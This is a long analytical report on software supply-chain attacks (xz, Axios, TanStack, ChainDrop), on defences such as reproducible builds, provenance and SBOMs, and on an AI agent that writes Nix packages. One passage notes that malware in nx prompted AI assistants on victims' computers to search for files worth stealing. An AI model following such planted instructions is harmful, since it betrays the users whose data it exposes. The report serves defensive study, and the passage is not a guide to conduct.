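xz is the compression program whose backdoor forced the mass rebuild on NixOS. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer and became a maintainer too. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could let its owner run commands through the remote login service on some Linux distributions. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found it five weeks later because logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long.

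The attacker disguised the backdoor's code as compressed test data in the public repository. The instructions that extracted it during a build were only in the release archive, the packaged copy of the source that distributions download. Projects often add generated files to these archives, so nobody expected an archive to match its repository exactly.

A rebuild from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor with matching hashes, which is why the Firstyear post concludes that reproducible builds would have missed the attack. A rebuild from the repository would have lacked the instructions that extracted the backdoor, so its output would have been clean and its hashes would have differed. Julien Malka, who studied how the backdoor affected NixOS, argues for comparing builds from the two sources.

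The argument is sound, but the comparison might not have exposed the backdoor. The hidden instructions added it only if they detected a Debian or RPM package build (RPM is the format that Fedora and openSUSE use), so two builds on NixOS might have matched. Rebuilding from the repository would have removed a good hiding place, but a trusted maintainer could have looked for another. Jia Tan could change the repository, so an attacker who expected the comparison could have put the instructions there as well, although other developers would then have had a chance to see them.

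### Axios: a stolen token and no provenance

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to fetch data from websites. In March 2026 an attacker used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions by hand. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, explains that the clearest warning sign was the lack of any record that these versions had come from a trusted publishing pipeline.

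A package manager that required provenance from the project's own pipeline would have rejected the malicious files before installation. If the attacker had not changed the repository, as the manual upload suggests, a rebuilder would also have found no source that produced them.

npm can't demand provenance from everybody yet, because so few packages have it. But a package manager can refuse a new version that lacks provenance if the previous one had it. Debian already applies the same logic to reproducibility.

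### TanStack: valid provenance on malicious packages

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, as reported in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Nobody stole an npm password or token beforehand. Tanner Linsley of TanStack set out the sequence in a report that same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* (2026) reproduces:

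1. A stranger proposed a change to the project. An automatic job that measures the size of the code ran the stranger's version before anyone had approved it.
2. That code saved altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the project's build jobs share to save time. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it, but the files stayed in the cache.
3. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, honest change. This started the release pipeline, which restored the altered files and ran them.
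4. The malicious code took the pipeline's identity token from memory and used it to publish packages directly to npm.

The signatures were genuine because the token was genuine. The provenance named the correct repository, workflow and build service, all of which had taken part. Several reports described the packages as having level 3 provenance. SLSA disputes this, because level 3 requires that no build can alter a cache that another build uses, reach the service's signing secrets or influence a later build's environment. The attacker did all three. The pipeline met only level 2, which doesn't require the service to isolate builds from each other.

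The attack also shows a limit of disposable machines. GitHub gives each job a new virtual machine and discards it afterwards, so the attacker could not stay on any of them. However, the project attached the same cache to each new machine. The cache entry's name came from a hash of the project's lockfile, not of the cached files, so altered files could have the name that the release pipeline requested. Nix's central cache has a similar weakness, because its paths depend on the build recipe rather than the built files.

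A separate rebuilder using the same source without the shared cache would have produced packages that lacked a 2.3-megabyte script and an extra listed dependency. Even a comparison that ignored descriptions would have caught the script. An engineer would probably have recognised the danger in much less than the half hour a typical mismatch takes.

A simpler warning sign was that new packages appeared on npm from two release runs that had failed. The malicious code had broken TanStack's own tests, so both runs skipped their normal publishing step. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes, but TanStack had no such alert. By Linsley's timeline, an outside researcher reported the malware at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload, although the same document elsewhere gives 20 minutes. Linsley considered the broken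 tests lucky, because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

The malware spread to more than 170 packages and reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Mandiant investigated and found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users. Rebuilding Grafana's releases would therefore not have revealed the intrusion.

### ChainDrop: a worm with two ways to publish

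On 4 August 2026, an attacker took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains keyv, a library for storing data. The attacker added malware to three of Wray's repositories and released 11 packages through the projects' own pipelines. The packages' provenance was valid and recorded the attacker's revision of the source. Likhith compared the malicious keyv release with the previous version and found two new files and a changed package description, while every compiled file was identical.

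When somebody installed one of these packages, a worm searched the machine for credentials. If it found a suitable npm token, it downloaded every package the victim could publish, added itself to each and uploaded the results. Likhith counted 433 republished packages from more than a dozen organisations.

The attacker had altered the repositories behind the 11 original packages, so rebuilding them from source would have reproduced the malware and matched the published versions. Microsoft found that many malicious versions of the republished packages had no corresponding change in the source, so a rebuilder would have found either a mismatch or no source. Rebuilding could have exposed up to 433 of the 444 packages, or 98 per cent, but the 11 it would have missed had about 515 million downloads a week between them.

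The worm also added settings files to some victims' repositories. These files could start the malware when a developer opened the project in VS Code or Claude Code, which helped the worm spread between developers, but the worm inserted malware directly into the packages it republished.

Published counts of the affected packages differ widely:

| Source | Packages | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Over 400 | – |
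| StepSecurity (Likhith) | 444 | 2,212 |
| Integrity360 | 452 | 2,251 |
| Aikido, quoted by TechRadar | 868 | 1,381 |
| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | – | Over 1,300 |

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up packages and versions. TechRadar's headline, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, gives Aikido's count of versions as a count of packages. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) correctly reports a similar figure as a count of versions. Integrity360's (2026) totals are so close to Likhith's that a slightly later count could explain the difference.

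Aikido's count is harder to reconcile, because it includes nearly twice as many packages as Likhith's but far fewer versions. A later count would have raised both figures, so timing alone doesn't explain the difference. Likhith found that the worm had republished dozens of old versions of some packages, and the two companies may have counted these differently. Neither seems to have explained the gap, so "more than 400 packages" is the safest description.

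Investigators also disagree about the provenance of the republished packages. Likhith says the worm attached provenance it had generated itself. Unit 42 (2026), Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that the code for doing this could run only in the release workflow of one project, opensearch-js, and never saw it run. Unit 42's account is more specific, so most republished packages probably had no valid provenance.

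Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that keyv's repository still contained the malware after npm had restored an older version. A new release built from that source would have been malicious again, and rebuilders would have confirmed that it matched the source.

A lockfile didn't always help either. Backstage, a widely used tool for software developers, had one, but its tests created a new application each time and installed the latest versions of that application's dependencies. Likhith found ten Backstage test runs that had contacted the worm's server. The runs held no long-lived credentials, and there was no evidence of loss.

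### Results for the four practices

The table shows what would have happened if each defence had been fully enforced at the time. "Exposed" means that a check would have revealed the problem, possibly after people had installed the software.

| Incident | Rebuild from the repository | Provenance from the expected source and builder | Second person approves source changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Exposed, but only to someone with the private source | No effect | No effect |
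| XZ | Exposed, if the build triggered the backdoor | Attacker would have had to put the whole backdoor in the repository | Uncertain, because the attacker was a trusted maintainer |
| Axios | Exposed | Blocked | No effect |
| TanStack | Exposed | No effect at level 2, blocked at level 3 | No effect |
| ChainDrop, 11 original packages | No effect | No effect | Probably blocked |
| ChainDrop, 433 republished packages | Exposed | Blocked for packages that already used provenance | No effect |

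SBOMs, declared configurations and attestation would each have had much the same effect in every incident. Once somebody had identified the malicious version, an SBOM would have helped defenders find copies of it, provided the SBOM included development tools. Two of ChainDrop's most popular packages, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, are part of ESLint, which developers use to check their code, so an SBOM of deployed software might omit both.

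A declared configuration would have made it easier to replace infected machines, but could not have recovered stolen credentials. Attestation would have rejected the malicious software only if the reference value had come from an independent, clean build.

### Delays, install scripts and stronger logins

Simpler measures, such as waiting before installing a new version, would have stopped several of these attacks. npm withdrew the malicious keyv release after about 100 minutes, well within the three-day delay in GitHub's Dependabot. *TanStack Attack*, in the newsletter Bytes, claims that a seven-day wait would have blocked most known supply-chain attacks of the past eight years. It gives no source, but the claim is plausible for attacks on registries.

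Waiting a week before adopting new releases would not have been enough to avoid the xz or SolarWinds compromises. But slow adoption did protect most Linux users from the xz backdoor, which had not reached the main stable distributions when Freund found it.

Waiting to install new versions can protect users even if nobody else installs them first, because security companies scan releases as soon as they appear. An attacker could respond by writing malware that stays inactive for the first week.

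Chainguard rebuilds popular packages from source for its customers, so it has a commercial reason to credit rebuilding. However, it says scanning and delays protected its customers from ChainDrop.

Blocking install scripts would also have stopped ChainDrop from starting in its usual way. npm 12 blocks them by default, and Microsoft recommended upgrading to it on the day of the attack, but the worm still reached many machines with older versions. TanStack's malware relied on a script in a dependency that npm fetched directly from GitHub, and npm 12 also blocks such dependencies by default.

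Attackers can avoid install scripts by putting malware in the code that runs when a program loads the package. In July, Microsoft (2026) described malware of this kind in packages from AsyncAPI, a project for documenting how programs exchange messages. Blocking install scripts still protects a machine that installs a package but never loads it.

Stronger logins work against stolen passwords and tokens. In September 2025, attackers used a fake npm website to take over the developer Junon's account and altered several popular packages (Krebs on Security, 2025). A security key that works only on the genuine site would have prevented the takeover. In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), GitHub promised stricter logins and more limited tokens. It now also makes important npm accounts read-only for 72 hours after their e-mail address changes, so that the real owner has time to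 react.

The ChainDrop worm could republish packages only if it found a token that allowed publishing without a second login factor, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026). If npm had already abolished such tokens, the worm would have needed another way to publish most of the 433 packages.

TanStack's pipeline had permission to publish without human approval, so stronger logins would not have helped. Linsley complained that trusted publishing allowed no review of individual releases. npm has since added staged publishing, which GitHub had announced in *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025). A pipeline can upload a release, but users can't install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor.

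InfoQ (2026) quotes the security researcher Adnan Khan, who urged everyone to turn on staged publishing, and a critic on the forum Hacker News who called it "a band aid". It is probably better than that, because a TanStack maintainer would have been suspicious of 84 unplanned releases. The malicious keyv release was harder to recognise. It looked like the expected version 6.0.0, so a busy maintainer might have approved it. Staged publishing also gives no protection when the maintainer is the attacker, as with xz.

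In June GitHub also restricted two steps used in the TanStack attack. Jobs that strangers can start can no longer change the shared cache, and GitHub's standard download step no longer downloads strangers' code in the riskiest kinds of job unless a project opts out. These changes require very little work from users compared with making a whole registry reproducible.

### Detection against the worm's speed

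Detection was fast in the ChainDrop incident, but the worm spread faster. The times below are measured from the release of the malicious keyv package at 09:35 UTC.

| Minutes after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | A package from an unrelated publisher appears with the worm inside |
| About 4 | Elastic's scanner alerts its staff |
| 43 | A developer posts the first public warning |
| 64 | npm begins removing malicious versions |
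| About 100 | npm restores the previous version of keyv |
| 225 | Likhith's count reaches 444 packages |

Elastic gives the time of its alert as 5:39 "EST". The time in the table is based on New York's summer time (EDT); if Elastic meant standard time, the alert came an hour later.

According to Likhith's timeline, the worm republished more than 400 of the 433 packages after the public warning. The warning could deter people from installing infected packages, but the worm already had the tokens it needed to publish more. To stop it, victims had to revoke those tokens or npm had to refuse the uploads. Every malicious package contained an identical copy of the main program, so npm could have rejected any upload containing a file with the same hash. The attacker could have evaded this filter by changing the file, but that would have taken some work.

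Other attacks on npm followed a similar pattern. According to Appwrite, Socket, another scanning company, claims that its scanner flagged every malicious TanStack version within six minutes of publication. TanStack's maintainers could not withdraw most of these versions themselves, because npm doesn't let developers remove a package that others depend on. In the September 2025 attack, according to United Nations University, Aikido's scanner detected the altered packages within minutes, but npm took hours to remove most of them.

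Rebuilding could have been nearly as quick as scanning. In Dietrich and White's tests of Python packages, each rebuild attempt took less than two minutes on average. Deciding whether a mismatch matters takes longer. To stop a worm that reaches a new publisher in three minutes, a package manager would have to hold every new version until rebuilders had confirmed it.

### The case against reproducible builds

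The Firstyear post argues that reproducible builds would not have stopped past attacks and use a great deal of time, money and electricity. It reviews 78 attacks in a catalogue kept by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body. Reproducible builds might have detected three of them (about 4 per cent), and other measures could have dealt with all three. In 30 attacks (38 per cent), the attackers had put malicious code into the source.

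The post suggests protecting signing keys in special hardware and recording every signed package in a public log, so that developers would notice a signature they hadn't made. It also quotes the security researcher Tavis Ormandy, who objects that a user who checks a program by rebuilding it must first produce a trusted copy, and then doesn't need the original.

Ormandy is right about a single user but overlooks that a few rebuilders can check a package for millions of people who will never build it themselves. SLSA adds that users could install the rebuilder's copy, which an attack on the original pipeline doesn't affect.

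The count of three is also too low. It covers changes made during packaging and thefts of signing keys, but excludes SolarWinds on the mistaken assumption that all builders would share the intruders' malware. Including SolarWinds raises the share to about 5 per cent. A rebuild would also expose packages that were uploaded with a stolen publishing password and differed from their source, but the post doesn't count these cases separately. Axios and most of ChainDrop were cases of this kind, and both happened after the post appeared.

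The sceptic's argument about cost is stronger. For Axios and most of the ChainDrop packages, better control of tokens would have prevented the attack more cheaply than rebuilding. Rebuilding is harder to replace when an intruder controls the build pipeline, because the pipeline will then sign whatever the intruder wants.

### How many attacks tamper with a build

Catalogues of attacks give only a rough limit on the share that rebuilding could have exposed. If the Firstyear post classified the 30 source attacks correctly, that limit is 48 of the 78 attacks, or 62 per cent. The true share is probably far lower, because catalogues also include packages that their authors wrote to be malicious. These match their source, so rebuilding would not expose them.

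Counting packages gives a much smaller share. In November 2025, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, a worm called IndonesianFoods published 44,000 malicious packages on npm. By comparison, the TanStack campaign and the republished part of ChainDrop affected about 600 packages. In June 2026, an attacker republished 141 packages from Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, within 45 minutes, according to Makari, in *Over 140 Popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack*. Together these make about 740 altered packages, or less than 2 per cent of the total:

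740 / (740 + 44,000) ≈ 0.017

This sample is four campaigns that happened to attract attention, so it can't give a reliable rate. Counting packages also gives one that nobody uses the same weight as keyv, which has 154 million downloads a week. Attackers alter popular packages because people already trust them, so tampering probably accounts for a much larger share of the harm than of the packages.

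Tampering with the build itself is rarer still. Of the five incidents, only SolarWinds and TanStack clearly involved it. In Axios and most of ChainDrop, the attackers altered packages without touching the victims' build pipelines.

### AI and ordinary automation

There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI in any of the five incidents. In TanStack and ChainDrop, the attackers made malicious changes under the author name "claude", an identity they invented to make their work look like an AI assistant's. ChainDrop also targeted AI users by stealing credentials for AI tools and starting itself through Claude Code's settings, but the attack did not need a language model to run.

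The worm followed a fixed routine of stealing a token, altering packages and uploading them. The changes to keyv were more elaborate, with plausible comments and a fake test, but either a person or a language model could have written them. There is clearer evidence of AI use in an earlier attack, in August 2025, when malware in the programming tool nx prompted AI assistants on victims' computers to look for files worth stealing.

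Copying explains much of the repetition. TechRadar reports that in May 2026, people claiming to belong to a group called TeamPCP released the source code of Shai-Hulud, the worm family that includes ChainDrop. Others could then adapt that code, with or without AI, instead of writing their own worm. The resulting program took about three minutes to reach another publisher, while the AI agent in the Argentine network needed 17 minutes to obtain credential hashes after changing tactics, so registries would need fast, automatic checks even if no attacker used AI.

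## Why organisations do not adopt these practices

Few registries or companies check packages automatically before installation, although experts think such checks are useful. Ladisa and colleagues asked 17 specialists to score 33 safeguards from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for cost. Ten of the specialists gave reproducible builds the top score for usefulness, but 12 rated their cost at 4 or 5. The table gives the average scores for some of the safeguards.

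| Safeguard | Usefulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on who can change the main branch of the source | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Stronger logins | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Code signing | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| A detailed SBOM | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Reproducible builds | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Building all dependencies from source | 3.0 | 4.1 |

By these scores, protecting the main branch is as useful as reproducible builds and costs half as much, so it makes sense for an organisation with little time to start there.

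A sample of seventeen people is too small to give precise percentages. Even if Ladisa and colleagues had chosen them at random, the share of all experts who would give reproducible builds the top score could be between about 36 and 78 per cent. The scores are also opinions from 2022, not measurements of what organisations spent.

### Learning and migration

Nix users find it hard to learn. NixOS's *Nix Community Survey 2024 Results* covers 2,290 responses, 41 per cent of them from self-described beginners. The organisers thought the answers hinted that Nix takes a year to learn and another three to five to master. Monis and colleagues report that the most common reasons respondents gave for not using Nix regularly were that they were still learning it, the barrier to entry was too high, the documentation was confusing, or the Nix language was an obstacle.

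NixOS's *2025 Community Survey Results* drew on 3,399 responses. Of the respondents, 10.2 per cent considered themselves advanced, and 4 per cent said they understood every error message. While 90.3 per cent used Nix on a personal computer, 21.4 per cent used it on production servers, up from 19 per cent in 2024. Different people answered each year, so the rise may not mean that more companies use Nix.

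Both surveys relied on volunteers, and the organisers advertised the 2024 one mainly where Nix users gather online. People who had tried Nix and given up were unlikely to see the survey, so the results probably understate the difficulties. The results are also of little use for understanding employers, because the organisers couldn't classify 58 per cent of the 2025 answers about workplace use. Of the remaining answers, those giving a clear yes made up 12.8 per cent of the total and those giving a clear no made up 29.2 per cent.

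Moving an existing product to a stricter build system can take years. Bazel, which Google released in 2015, requires developers to declare what each part of a program depends on, and then rebuilds only the parts that have changed. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Airbnb's move to Bazel took four and a half years. It also quotes Farid Zakaria, an engineer who spent a year on a large migration and found it far harder than he had expected from his experience at Google. Bazel suits companies that keep most of their code in one place and build everything from source, which few open-source developers do.

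### Continuing maintenance

Some projects make the migration and later reverse it. Alfadel and McIntosh (2024), in *The Classics Never Go Out of Style*, searched 35,102 active open-source projects and found 542 that had adopted Bazel. Of these, 61 (11 per cent) had abandoned it, after a median of 638 days. Fifty of the 61 left a record of why, and some gave more than one reason.

| Reason for leaving Bazel | Projects |
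|---|---|
| It worked poorly with a platform or tool they needed | 13 |
| A project they followed had left | 13 |
| The programming language's own build tool was good enough | 11 |
| Maintenance and troubleshooting were too difficult | 10 |
| Outside contributors or users struggled with it | 7 |
| Another project that had needed Bazel no longer did | 3 |
| It had only been an experiment | 2 |

Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, stopped using the Bazel build system in 2021 after more than four years, and several related projects followed. It had maintained a second build system throughout that time. Typically, projects that dropped Bazel had two build systems and those that kept it had one, so part of the burden may have come from maintaining two systems.

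These departures don't necessarily make builds less reproducible. Thirty-seven of the 61 projects were written mainly in Go, whose own compiler and tools now give identical results on any computer. Leaving can still make builds slower, use more computing resources and raise the cost of automated builds. *The Cost of Downgrading Build Systems* (2025) measured these penalties and recommends that teams run their own tests before deciding.

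Reproducible builds need upkeep. For *It's like flossing your teeth* (2023), Fourné, Wermke and colleagues interviewed 24 developers in autumn 2022, recruiting most of them through the Reproducible Builds project's mailing list. Thirteen gave reasons against the work, including its repetitiveness and a lack of support from their organisations. Some complained of "moving goalposts", because a package could lose its reproducible status when tested under a new condition, such as a different system setting.

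Developers can't always fix an unreproducible build themselves, because the cause may be in somebody else's code. One interviewee said that when developers send a fix to the other project, the most common response is silence. Another said that an older project was conservative about changing its build process. These complaints are credible because nearly all the interviewees already supported reproducible builds, but the study can't show how common such problems are among developers in general.

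### Old and closed software

*S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meeting of 18 practitioners from 17 companies. One participant's company had been running a build pipeline for more than 30 years. Collecting the documents to certify that it was secure was "a nightmare". The team also struggled to find a security tool that supported the project's build system, and the one it found didn't work because the company had customised the system too heavily.

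Large companies can have dozens of such products, many of them from businesses they bought. The products may have no lockfile for an SBOM tool to read, and the people who understood the build may have left. Open-source dependencies can also lose their maintainers. In a 2026 talk, Enck cited research that 15 per cent of widely used npm packages had been abandoned. There may be nobody to accept a fix to the builds of those packages.

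Closed source code adds a legal barrier. As with SolarWinds, only the vendor or an auditor with access to the source can rebuild the program, so customers have to trust one of them.

### Records that nobody checks

Producing an SBOM is easier than using one. Participants at the 2025 meeting feared that companies would produce SBOMs only to meet a requirement, and some said that suppliers "greenwash" theirs to hide security problems. One participant had received few requests for SBOMs from customers, although the company used its own internally to track components.

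Contracts can make this worse. Enck points out that customers demand software with "no known vulnerabilities", which is practically impossible when a program has hundreds of dependencies. A supplier that provides a complete SBOM may be giving the customer proof that it broke the contract, while a supplier that provides an incomplete one appears to comply. Customers would get more complete SBOMs if they instead asked how quickly the supplier repaired serious flaws.

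Some participants still valued SBOMs, because preparing one made a company examine its own software, and a supplier willing to discuss its SBOM was probably more open about security in general. Participants also disagreed about reproducible builds. Several saw little value in getting the same output twice and preferred provenance. The meeting's rules prevented Lin and colleagues from naming speakers or their employers, and they didn't count opinions, so the discussion can't be used to rank the problems it identified.

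### Attested software that outsiders can't rebuild

Remote attestation is much less useful if customers can't connect the approved hash to source code. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tried to make that connection for 115 deployments of software that runs in trusted execution environments. For 88, the developers hadn't published the source code or hadn't published a reference value or finished program to compare it with. The researchers could reproduce the hash for ten of the other 27, though three of those required unpublished information from the developers. In all, they couldn't connect the hash to source code for 91 per cent of the deployments.

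Some of these failures came from how projects handled keys. Secret, the blockchain system whose master key researchers had already extracted, included an undisclosed key in its Intel SGX version, so nobody outside the project could reproduce the build. Protected versions of the database MongoDB and the web server Nginx created a new certificate during every build, which changed the hash. Their developers could have delivered the certificate after the machine passed attestation, but chose the method that was easier to deploy.

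Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the 62 SGX software developers they invited. Only one called reproducibility a priority, and eight gave it little or no priority. Seven thought "reproducible" meant that other people could repeat a program's results, not that they could rebuild the same file. One developer said that attestation itself was so difficult to use that teams were still working on more basic problems, such as getting their software to compile.

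So far, the work has taken moderate effort from the teams that did it. One team assigned an employee to it full-time for five or six weeks and still expected it to need much effort in the future. Another estimated that it had taken 5 to 10 per cent of its development budget over the years. Both teams succeeded, so projects with older or more complicated software could need far more.

One interviewee pointed out that publishing the source of an urgent fix, which outsiders need in order to rebuild it, also shows attackers the flaw before every user has updated. The risk is greater now that an AI agent can turn a patch into an exploit within hours. Developers can delay publication, as Apple does with its server images, but outsiders cannot check the fix in the meantime.

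### Who pays and who gains

The producer pays to make a build reproducible, but most of the security benefit goes to users, and only if rebuilders check the package and installation tools act on the result:

yearly benefit = users × loss avoided per user × share of releases rebuilt × share of users whose tools act on the result

Suppose that the calendar package in the tennis club's booking service has 100,000 users, and a fully working system would save each of them an average of €0.50 a year. If rebuilders check half of its releases and 2 per cent of users have tools that act on the results, the benefit is

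100,000 × €0.50 × 0.5 × 0.02 = €500

If the work takes the author 200 hours at €50 an hour, it costs €10,000. If tools acted on the results for everyone, the yearly benefit would rise to €25,000, which would justify the cost, but the author would still receive none of it. These amounts are invented, but they illustrate why each group might wait for the others. Authors see few rebuilders, rebuilders see few tools that use their results, and the makers of those tools see too few reproducible packages.

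Customers put little pressure on producers to make builds reproducible. The only developer Wilde and colleagues interviewed who prioritised reproducibility also used it as a selling point. Customers liked the idea, but once they learned what checking a build involved, they were satisfied with a ticked box. Another developer thought companies would invest only after a major attack. Successful prevention is hard to advertise, and 23 of Fourné and colleagues' 24 interviewees couldn't name a security incident that involved reproducible builds. The other had found a signing key's passphrase in a published package after a rebuild didn't match.

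Companies have a better reason to make their builds reproducible when the benefit is their own. One interviewee's employer started working on reproducibility because undeclared dependencies kept breaking the build. Each failure took half a day to fix and stopped about 500 people from building anything, a loss of some 250 working days. Reproducible builds also let a company reuse finished parts instead of building them again, and Fourné and colleagues found that businesses cared most about this saving. However, a company can get all these benefits without publishing anything that outsiders could check.

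Volunteers have the weakest incentive. In an essay called *I am not a supplier*, which Enck cites, the open-source developer Thomas Depierre objected to talk of a software supply chain. A supplier normally has a contract and gets paid, but most open-source authors have no contract with the companies that use their code and receive no income from them. If the tennis club's developers want the calendar package to be reproducible, they can pay the author or do the work themselves, but they have no right to demand it from the author. Fourné and colleagues likewise call for industry funding.

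### What EU and US rules require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software, from baby monitors to apps. Its first major duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must now report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, through the platform that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

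According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw or a severe incident has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a remedy becoming available for a flaw, or within a month for an incident. These reports go to the authorities, so they don't directly shorten the time a customer is exposed.

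The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027 (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). Manufacturers will then have to prepare an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, but it only has to cover top-level dependencies, and they don't have to publish it. The SBOM for the club's booking service could list the eight packages its developers chose and none of the dozens that those packages brought in. A library such as Log4j often enters a program as a dependency of another package, so an SBOM could meet the legal requirement and still omit it.

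According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, products on the market before December 2027 are generally exempt from the new duties unless their makers substantially modify them later. The reporting duties still apply to these products, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them. The Act also exempts open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which partly answers Depierre's objection. Foundations and companies that support open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties as "stewards".

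US federal rules have become looser. President Biden's 2021 executive order led the government to require its software suppliers to certify that they had developed their software securely. In January 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget withdrew this requirement. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs, and may still ask for the old certification form or a software bill of materials (SBOM).

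The US Commerce Department's 2021 list of minimum elements for an SBOM has seven data fields, including each component's supplier, name and version. In August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a draft that would add more, including each component's hash and the name of the tool that generated the SBOM. A hash would help defenders match an SBOM entry to a file.

None of these EU or US rules requires reproducible builds. The US National Security Agency has recommended them, but Fourné and colleagues note that neither of Biden's executive orders on cybersecurity and supply chains mentioned them. Debian's rule for its testing collection is stricter than any of these laws because it can stop an unreproducible package from reaching users.

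There is some evidence that mandates change how companies behave. At the 2025 meeting, participants said the US order had made executives pay attention, and some thought that requiring a chief executive to sign the form had improved company culture. Others described companies doing the minimum. The form asked executives to certify compliance only to the best of their knowledge. Software released before a certain date was exempt, so some companies avoided giving a product a new version number. Changing the software while keeping the old number would also have made it harder to look up known flaws by version.

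These are anecdotes from 17 companies, and Lin and colleagues didn't compare security before and after the order. Counting the SBOMs companies produced wouldn't show whether security improved either. A better measure would be how often customers searched them after a serious flaw became public, and how much sooner they then installed the repair. No such study appears to exist.

### Organisations that adopted early

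The early adopters of reproducible builds had unusually strong reasons to worry about secret changes to their software. A backdoor in Bitcoin Core, the main program for running the Bitcoin network, could let a thief take users' money. Tor, which adopted reproducible builds in 2013, hides its users' location and browsing, sometimes from governments. An attacker could gain a great deal by tampering with either program, and many users had chosen these programs because they didn't want to trust anyone.

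Reproducible builds also protect the developers. Fourteen of Fourné and colleagues' interviewees mentioned coercion, and one imagined a kidnapper demanding that a developer add malware to a release. If outsiders can rebuild the release, the developer can truthfully answer that somebody would notice, so the threat is less likely to work. Rebuilding would also expose malware added by an intruder who takes over a developer's computer, but not by one who can change the public source without anybody objecting.

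Debian had a much larger task, with tens of thousands of packages from unrelated authors. *Reproducible Builds*, a 2021 article by Chris Lamb and Stefano Zacchiroli, describes more than seven years of work across many projects. Volunteers sent fixes to hundreds of projects and to widely used compilers, where one fix could correct many packages. Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, also benefited and began releasing reproducible disk images in 2017.

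Most participants in Fourné and colleagues' study were motivated by software quality as well as security, and 11 said individual developers had started the work without waiting for their projects to decide. Such initiative helped in communities where a volunteer could change the build directly. In a large company, a separate team often controls the build pipeline, and Wilde and colleagues' interviewees most often named limited control over the build environment as their obstacle. A developer there who wanted reproducible builds would first need a manager to approve the time and the other team to change its pipeline.

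## Experiments on whether AI makes these practices cheaper

Writing build recipes and repairing them when something changes is part of the work that puts organisations off these practices. An AI agent can now write a Nix package recipe for less than a dollar, although people still have to check it.

### Writing and repairing Nix packages

Vibenix, the agent that Monis and colleagues built, needs only the address of a project's source code:

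1. A helper program downloads the source and writes the part of the recipe that identifies it, including its hash.
2. A language model reads the project's introduction and list of files, works out which tools the build needs, and chooses a template, such as the one for Python libraries.
3. Nix tries to build the package in its sandbox.
4. If the build fails, the model reads the error log, searches Nixpkgs for missing dependencies and edits the recipe. Nix then tries again.
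5. The process ends when a build succeeds or the agent reaches its limit on attempts.

With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, Vibenix built 95.3 per cent of 466 packages. A rival tool, nix-ai-help, which prompts a model for a recipe once and doesn't test the result, built 5.6 per cent of the 427 packages it could attempt. Repeated attempts explain most of the difference. With almost all its other features switched off, Vibenix still built 85.8 per cent of a smaller sample, and nearly all its successful builds came within the first five attempts.

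A package can build and still not work. It may look for another program in a folder that doesn't exist under Nix, or lack a library that it needs only when it runs. When Monis and colleagues checked 100 packages by hand, only 47 per cent worked. Vibenix has an optional refinement stage, in which the model runs the package in a virtual machine and uses what it finds to correct the recipe. With up to three rounds of this, 82 per cent worked. In that run 92.9 per cent of packages built, so the share of all attempts that gave a working package was roughly

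0.929 × 0.82 ≈ 0.76

Automatic tests that human maintainers had written for the same software did not detect this improvement. 88.5 per cent of packages passed without refinement and 87.5 per cent passed with it. Monis and colleagues suspect that the tests did not run for some packages, for example because the model had packaged a Python library as an application. A company that relied on such tests alone would have accepted many broken packages.

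Vibenix can also update existing recipes. Monis and colleagues tested it on 267 updates that needed more than a new version number, and 87.6 per cent of them built, taking about 11 minutes each on average. The manual check didn't include these packages, and the share that worked is probably lower than the share that built.

The tasks were also easier than many that a company would face. People had already packaged all of this software for Nix, and Monis and colleagues left out packages that needed changes to the source code or took more than 15 minutes to build. More than half were Python projects and only seven used Node.js, so the results are weak evidence about software like the tennis club's booking service. Models have improved a great deal since Haiku 4.5, though, and a current one would probably do better on the same tasks.

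### A bill for 300 packages

Suppose a company wants to move 300 packages to Nix. With refinement, Haiku 4.5 cost $0.33 per package. Monis and colleagues give no figure for human review. The closest substitute is the 30 to 60 minutes that members of Solarin's team spent investigating each mismatched package, so this example assumes 45 minutes per review at $100 an hour. It also assumes that an engineer needs four hours to write a recipe by hand or to fix one that the agent got wrong.

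At the study's success rates, 21 packages would not build and another 50 would build but not work, which leaves 71 for engineers to fix.

| Cost | With Vibenix | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | $99 | – |
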